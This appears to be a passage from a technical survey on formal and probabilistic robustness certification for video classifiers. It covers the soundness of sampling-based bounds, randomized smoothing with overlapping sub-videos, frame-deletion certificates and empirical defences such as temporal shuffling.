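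CROWN also failed on the smallest MNIST network, which has only 320 inputs. A layer with 64 filters would have 20,480 neurons, and a full table of coefficients between two such layers would take 1.7 gigabytes. Verification requires several such tables at once, but they should fit in memory. The failure probably came from the particular implementation, since α,β-CROWN handles image networks with thousands of inputs.

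### An estimate next to a proof

The paper reports that, in a direct comparison with VideoStar, STBP verified 99.98%, 93.1% and 91.2% of the traffic-sign videos at ε = 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, in at most 0.17 seconds each. These figures come from a third version of STBP, which uses sampling. It encloses the first-layer ranges in the smallest possible ellipsoid, picks random points on the ellipsoid's surface, runs the rest of the network on each point, and records the lowest and highest scores. Varghese and colleagues state that the result is a statistical estimate, not a certificate.

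Sampling points on the ellipsoid gives a far too optimistic estimate of how much an attacker can change the output. Suppose the first layer has 10,000 neurons that can each move by r, and the rest of the network adds them up. An attacker can change the sum by up to 10,000r. At a random point on the ellipsoid, the sum typically changes by only about 100r because the individual changes mostly cancel. Among 75 such points, the number used in the MNIST tests, the largest change averages about 240r, or 2.4% of the maximum.

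Sampling more points would not turn the estimate into a proof. The paper includes a theorem that the method is sound if the sampled points cover the ellipsoid's surface well enough, but the proof assumes that a network's highest score lies on that surface. This assumption fails for the small ReLU network −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes −|x|. On the interval from −1 to 1, its maximum output is 0, at x = 0, while its output at both ends is −1. Checking the entire boundary would therefore give a false upper bound of −1.

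The comparison has other problems. A result of 99.98% is impossible for 215 videos, since 214 would be 99.53% and all 215 would be 100%. The two methods also ran on different networks. STBP's had 71.23% clean accuracy and VideoStar's had 87.5%. The paper gives no traffic-sign results for its two sound versions, so VideoStar's 196, 161 and 123 videos are the only certified results in the comparison. The thousandfold difference in runtime is therefore between computing a proof with VideoStar and doing a few dozen trial runs with STBP.

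Sampling can support a weaker but still precise guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues add a probabilistic mode to NNV that trains a simple stand-in for the network and measures the stand-in's error on 9,230 random inputs. With 99.9% confidence, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. They tested this mode on an object detector for still images, where each property took about two minutes. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

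### Rotations and camera movement

A small rotation changes almost every pixel, often by a lot, yet it depends on a single angle. Verifiers can use this to prove robustness for still images. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds each pixel's value over a range of camera positions and passes those bounds to a verifier. When the camera could roll by up to 5 degrees, 61% of the MNIST cases and 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases were provably robust. When it could tilt up or down by the same amount, only 5% of the MNIST cases and 10% of the CIFAR-10 cases were. No traffic-sign case was certified for any movement, but 178 runs timed out, so this is weak evidence that the traffic-sign networks are fragile.

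For video, *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) introduces H²V. This method replaces several transformation parameters, such as an angle and a zoom factor, with a single position t along a Hilbert curve, a line folded so tightly that it fills the whole parameter space. It then searches the curve for the point where the correct label's lead is smallest. Zhang and colleagues applied H²V to long clips from UCF101 and Kinetics, another collection of human activities, and according to Varghese and colleagues it handles 3D CNNs, large residual networks and vision transformers.

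The search relies on a limit to how fast the lead can change. With two parameters, moving a distance s along the curve changes the lead by at most H√s, where H is the Hölder constant. If H is 2 and the lead at some point is 0.5, the label cannot change within a distance of (0.5/2)² = 1/16 on either side. Eight evenly spaced runs of the network with that lead would cover the whole curve. If H is really 4, each run covers only 1/64 on either side, and the same eight runs prove robustness for a quarter of the curve.

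H²V estimates H from previous runs and refines the estimate as it goes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and return an incorrect result. H²V's results are therefore strong tests, not certificates in the sense used here.

The approach also depends on having few parameters. With n parameters, the square root becomes an n-th root. If every frame of a 16-frame clip could rotate by its own angle, a lead of 0.5 with H = 2 would make the label safe for only (1/4)¹⁶ of the curve on either side of each run, and covering the whole curve would take about two billion runs.

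## Can random noise certify large video classifiers?

A verifier that bounds every layer of a video network soon runs out of time or memory. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it needs only the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of a clip. The network can therefore contain max pooling, attention or recurrent layers. As with images, the certificate is probabilistic and applies to the majority vote over the noisy copies.

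### Voting over parts of a video

Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth-Reduce*, combine smoothing with a second kind of vote. For images, their method classifies overlapping patches and merges the scores. For videos, it uses overlapping sub-videos, and each noisy sample takes four steps:

1. Cut the video into k overlapping sub-videos.
2. Add separate Gaussian noise to each one.
3. Run the classifier on each, which gives a score for every label.
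4. Merge the scores by taking either the highest or the mean score for each label, and return the label that comes out on top.

The method needs no retraining. Joshi and colleagues tested it on UCF101 with 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep 3D CNN far larger than those that layer-by-layer verifiers have handled. They used sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames and chunks of 8 or 16 frames.

The classifier's accuracy collapsed when they added noise, and memory limited them to 1,000 samples per video, compared with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used for images. They plot certified accuracy on video against the radius but give no table of values and do not state k, so it is hard to tell how much the method improves on standard smoothing for video.

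Other video networks also lose accuracy under noise. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, applied smoothing to four pretrained networks, using 1,900 videos from Kinetics-400 that all four had classified correctly. With smoothing, accuracy on the unaltered videos fell from 100% to between 76% and 81%. Placing a denoiser in front of the classifier raised it to between 88% and 92%. The guarantee still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser and the network together form one classifier that can be smoothed. To assess robustness, Hwang and colleagues measured only accuracy under attack and did not compute certified radii.

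### What 1,000 samples can certify

The radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is a lower bound on the top label's share of the vote. With few samples this bound stays well below 1, even if every copy gets the same label. Joshi and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 0.001%, which lowers the bound further. The table shows the largest radius for a unanimous vote and for a vote in which 99% of the copies agree.

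| Samples | Failure probability | Unanimous vote | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.28σ | 1.87σ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 3.68σ | 2.28σ |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

The number of samples matters much more than the failure probability, especially when the vote is nearly unanimous. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, certifying a radius of 1 requires σ to be at least 0.44, or 112 colour steps, even if all 1,000 samples agree. If 100,000 samples agreed, 67 colour steps would be enough at a failure probability of 0.1%. With fewer samples, the designer therefore has to add more noise, which lowers accuracy further.

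Memory shouldn't limit the total number of samples, because a program can process the copies in small batches and keep only the vote counts. The limit is time, because each sample takes k runs of the network. With four sub-videos, 100,000 samples would take 400,000 runs for one video.

Large image-and-text models face the same problem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 samples per certificate, which would make smoothing infeasible for such models. Its theory allows 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss of radius. The table is consistent with this for votes that are clear but not unanimous. At 99% agreement and a failure probability of 0.1%, using a hundredth of the samples reduces the radius by only 14%.

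### A radius of 1 is a third of a colour step

A 16-frame colour clip at 112 × 112 pixels has 602,112 values. If an attacker spreads a change of ℓ2 length 1 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1/√602,112, or 0.33 of a colour step. Certifying against a full step in every value would take a radius of about 3. With 1,000 samples, that radius requires noise with σ of at least 1.3, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

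The same radius covers larger changes when fewer values change, such as 1.3 steps for every value in a single frame. If a speck of dirt affects one value in each of the 16 frames, a radius of 1 covers a change of 64 steps to each of those values.

Longer clips aren't necessarily harder to certify, because a classifier can average out noise that differs from frame to frame. Averaging 16 noisy frames of a motionless scene reduces the noise by a factor of four. The designer could then use four times as much noise as for a single frame, which would cancel the effect of the longer clip on the radius. A network gets this benefit only if it has learned to average frames, and motion makes averaging harder.

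Smoothing can also be limited to the perturbations that Varghese and colleagues study, which are the same in every frame. If the procedure adds the same random noise to all frames, such a perturbation counts once instead of 16 times. A radius of 1 then allows 1.3 colour steps per value in every frame, four times as much as before. However, the classifier can no longer average out the noise across frames, so it would probably tolerate only a smaller σ.

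Perturbations shared across all frames are still dangerous. Hwang and colleagues attacked the 3D CNN I3D with changes of up to 4/255. Accuracy fell from 100% to 17.9% when the perturbation had to be the same in every frame, and to 0.3% when it could differ between frames.

### Separate noise for the same frame

*Smooth-Reduce* may also overstate its radii. If sub-videos overlap, one frame can appear in several of them, and the algorithm adds separate noise to each appearance. The paper's radius formula does not correct for this. The following argument is not from the paper, but it uses only the standard smoothing theorem.

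Suppose each frame appears in at most m sub-videos. The merged classifier takes all k noisy sub-videos as one joint input. If an attacker changes one frame by a length of d, the same change appears in up to m places, so the joint input changes by up to d√m. Smoothing certifies a radius for the joint input, so the guaranteed radius for the video can be smaller by a factor of √m.

A small example shows that this loss can happen. Let the "video" be a single number x = 1 that appears in four sub-videos. Each sub-video receives independent noise with σ = 1, and its score for label A is the noisy number. The classifier returns A if the mean of the four scores is above zero. Averaging the scores halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier returns A with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. The uncorrected formula gives a radius of 2, but the most frequent label changes as soon as x drops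 below 0, a distance of only 1.

If all four sub-videos share the same noise instead, A wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the formula gives the correct radius of 1. Separate noise raised A's probability of winning without making the classifier more robust. Some of the improvement that *Smooth-Reduce* reports over standard smoothing could come from this effect.

The size of the error depends on the overlap. If 64-frame sub-videos start every 16 frames, a frame in the middle of the video appears in four of them, and the guaranteed radius is half the stated one. The best possible result from 1,000 samples would then be 1.14σ instead of 2.28σ. The true radius may be larger than the corrected one, but the vote doesn't prove that it is.

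The simplest way to repair the certificate is to divide the radius by √m. Another is to add noise to the whole video once and cut the sub-videos from the noisy copy, so that the standard theorem applies directly. A third is to average each label's probability over the noise and the sub-videos, and certify that average instead of a count of winning labels. Each sub-video's probability then has its own smoothing guarantee, and the average needs no correction for overlap.

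A certificate for data streams also has to account for overlap. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) studies models that make each prediction from the last w items. It proves that an attack can lower average performance by at most wψ(ε), where ε is the average size of the change and ψ measures how far such a change can shift the distribution of noisy inputs. If ε is a twentieth of σ, ψ is about 0.02, so a model with a two-item window loses at most 4 percentage points and one with a 16-item window loses at most 32.

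This method needs only one noisy copy per prediction, which would suit live video. But the guarantee covers average performance over the stream, so it doesn't certify any single prediction. Kumar and colleagues tested it on activity-recognition and speech data, not on video.

### Certificates for replaced frames

Random deletion can certify a video against an attacker who replaces a few frames completely. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Each recording has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. The method keeps a random 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames, classifies them, and repeats this 100 times. A replaced frame can affect one of these votes only if it was kept for that vote.

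Wang and colleagues certified more than 40% of the test recordings against an attacker who could modify 8 image frames and 8 audio frames. Eight image frames are 7% of the images, but eight audio frames are only 0.01% of the audio, so the guarantee for the audio is very weak.

Certified accuracy fell to zero at 10 frames of each kind because 100 votes were too few. A random selection misses all 8 + 8 modified frames with probability 0.61, so the top label needs a lead of at least 2 × (1 − 0.61), or 0.78. For 10 + 10 frames, the probability is 0.54 and the required lead is 0.93. With eight emotions and a failure probability of 0.1%, 100 unanimous votes prove only that the top label's probability is at least 0.914. This is too low to establish the required lead, so no recording could pass, however robust the classifier was. A thousand unanimous votes would be enough. From 12 + 12 frames on,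 the selection misses all the modified frames less than half the time, and no number of votes can give a certificate with these settings.

The same limit affects the comparison with an older method, randomized ablation, which draws 3,000 frames from a single list of images and audio. Wang and colleagues report that it certified 0% at 8 + 8, but each selection misses all 16 modified frames with probability 0.54, so even 100 unanimous votes could not have produced a certificate there. The result doesn't show how the two methods would compare with more votes.

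Wang and colleagues' certificate also covers changes to a video's length. Certified accuracy stayed above 40% when the attacker could add 10 frames but not delete any, and above 60% when the attacker could delete 10 but not add any. The deletion guarantee also covers frames lost to a bad connection.

Keeping fewer frames strengthens the guarantee. In the extreme case, the classifier labels each image frame separately. The vote then works like the one over narrow image bands, except that each replaced frame affects only one of the 108 votes. A result of 81 to 27 would certify the label against any 26 replaced frames. This certificate is deterministic and takes only 108 runs of the classifier.

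Such a classifier ignores motion, so it cannot distinguish opening a door from closing one. The loss of accuracy on common benchmarks may be moderate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each video with copies of one of its frames, their four networks still classified between 62% and 69% of the videos correctly.

### Masks that follow a patch

Certification methods that mask adversarial patches have so far been developed mainly for still images. Lyu and colleagues suggest extending their masking method to video, but the flaw in its voting rule would have to be fixed first.

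PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks would apply directly to a patch that stays in one place, such as dirt on the lens. The defence would apply the same mask to every frame and check 666 masked clips instead of 666 masked images. A moving patch is much harder to handle because, if it could jump anywhere between frames, choosing one of 36 masks separately for each of 16 frames would give about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations. A practical method would have to assume a limit on how fast the patch can move.

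### Shuffled frames

Some video defences use randomness but don't prove robustness. Hwang and colleagues' temporal shuffling builds a new video from short runs of frames taken from nearby positions, and averages the predictions for ten such videos. Because an attack depends on which change appears in which frame, shuffling can disrupt it while leaving the scene recognisable. Under a standard gradient attack with ε = 4/255, shuffling raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3% to 94.1%. Under an attack designed for random defences, I3D reached 97.6% with shuffling, but X3D, a smaller network, reached only 52.2%.

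*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) later reported much less favourable results. It tested several defences on 100 Kinetics-400 videos, using attacks adapted to the defence where possible. Under the same kind of gradient attack with ε = 8/255, average accuracy was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% with no defence. Rotating the frames worked best, at 14.0%. The attack was twice as large as the original one and the networks were different, so these results don't refute the earlier measurements, but they show that those measurements are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

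*VCR-Bench* also includes randomized smoothing among its ten defences, but the published comparison has no results for it. Testing it could show whether smoothed video classifiers resist attacks beyond their certified radius. Changing every value in a 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 pixels by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 34, far outside any radius that smoothing could certify with moderate noise.
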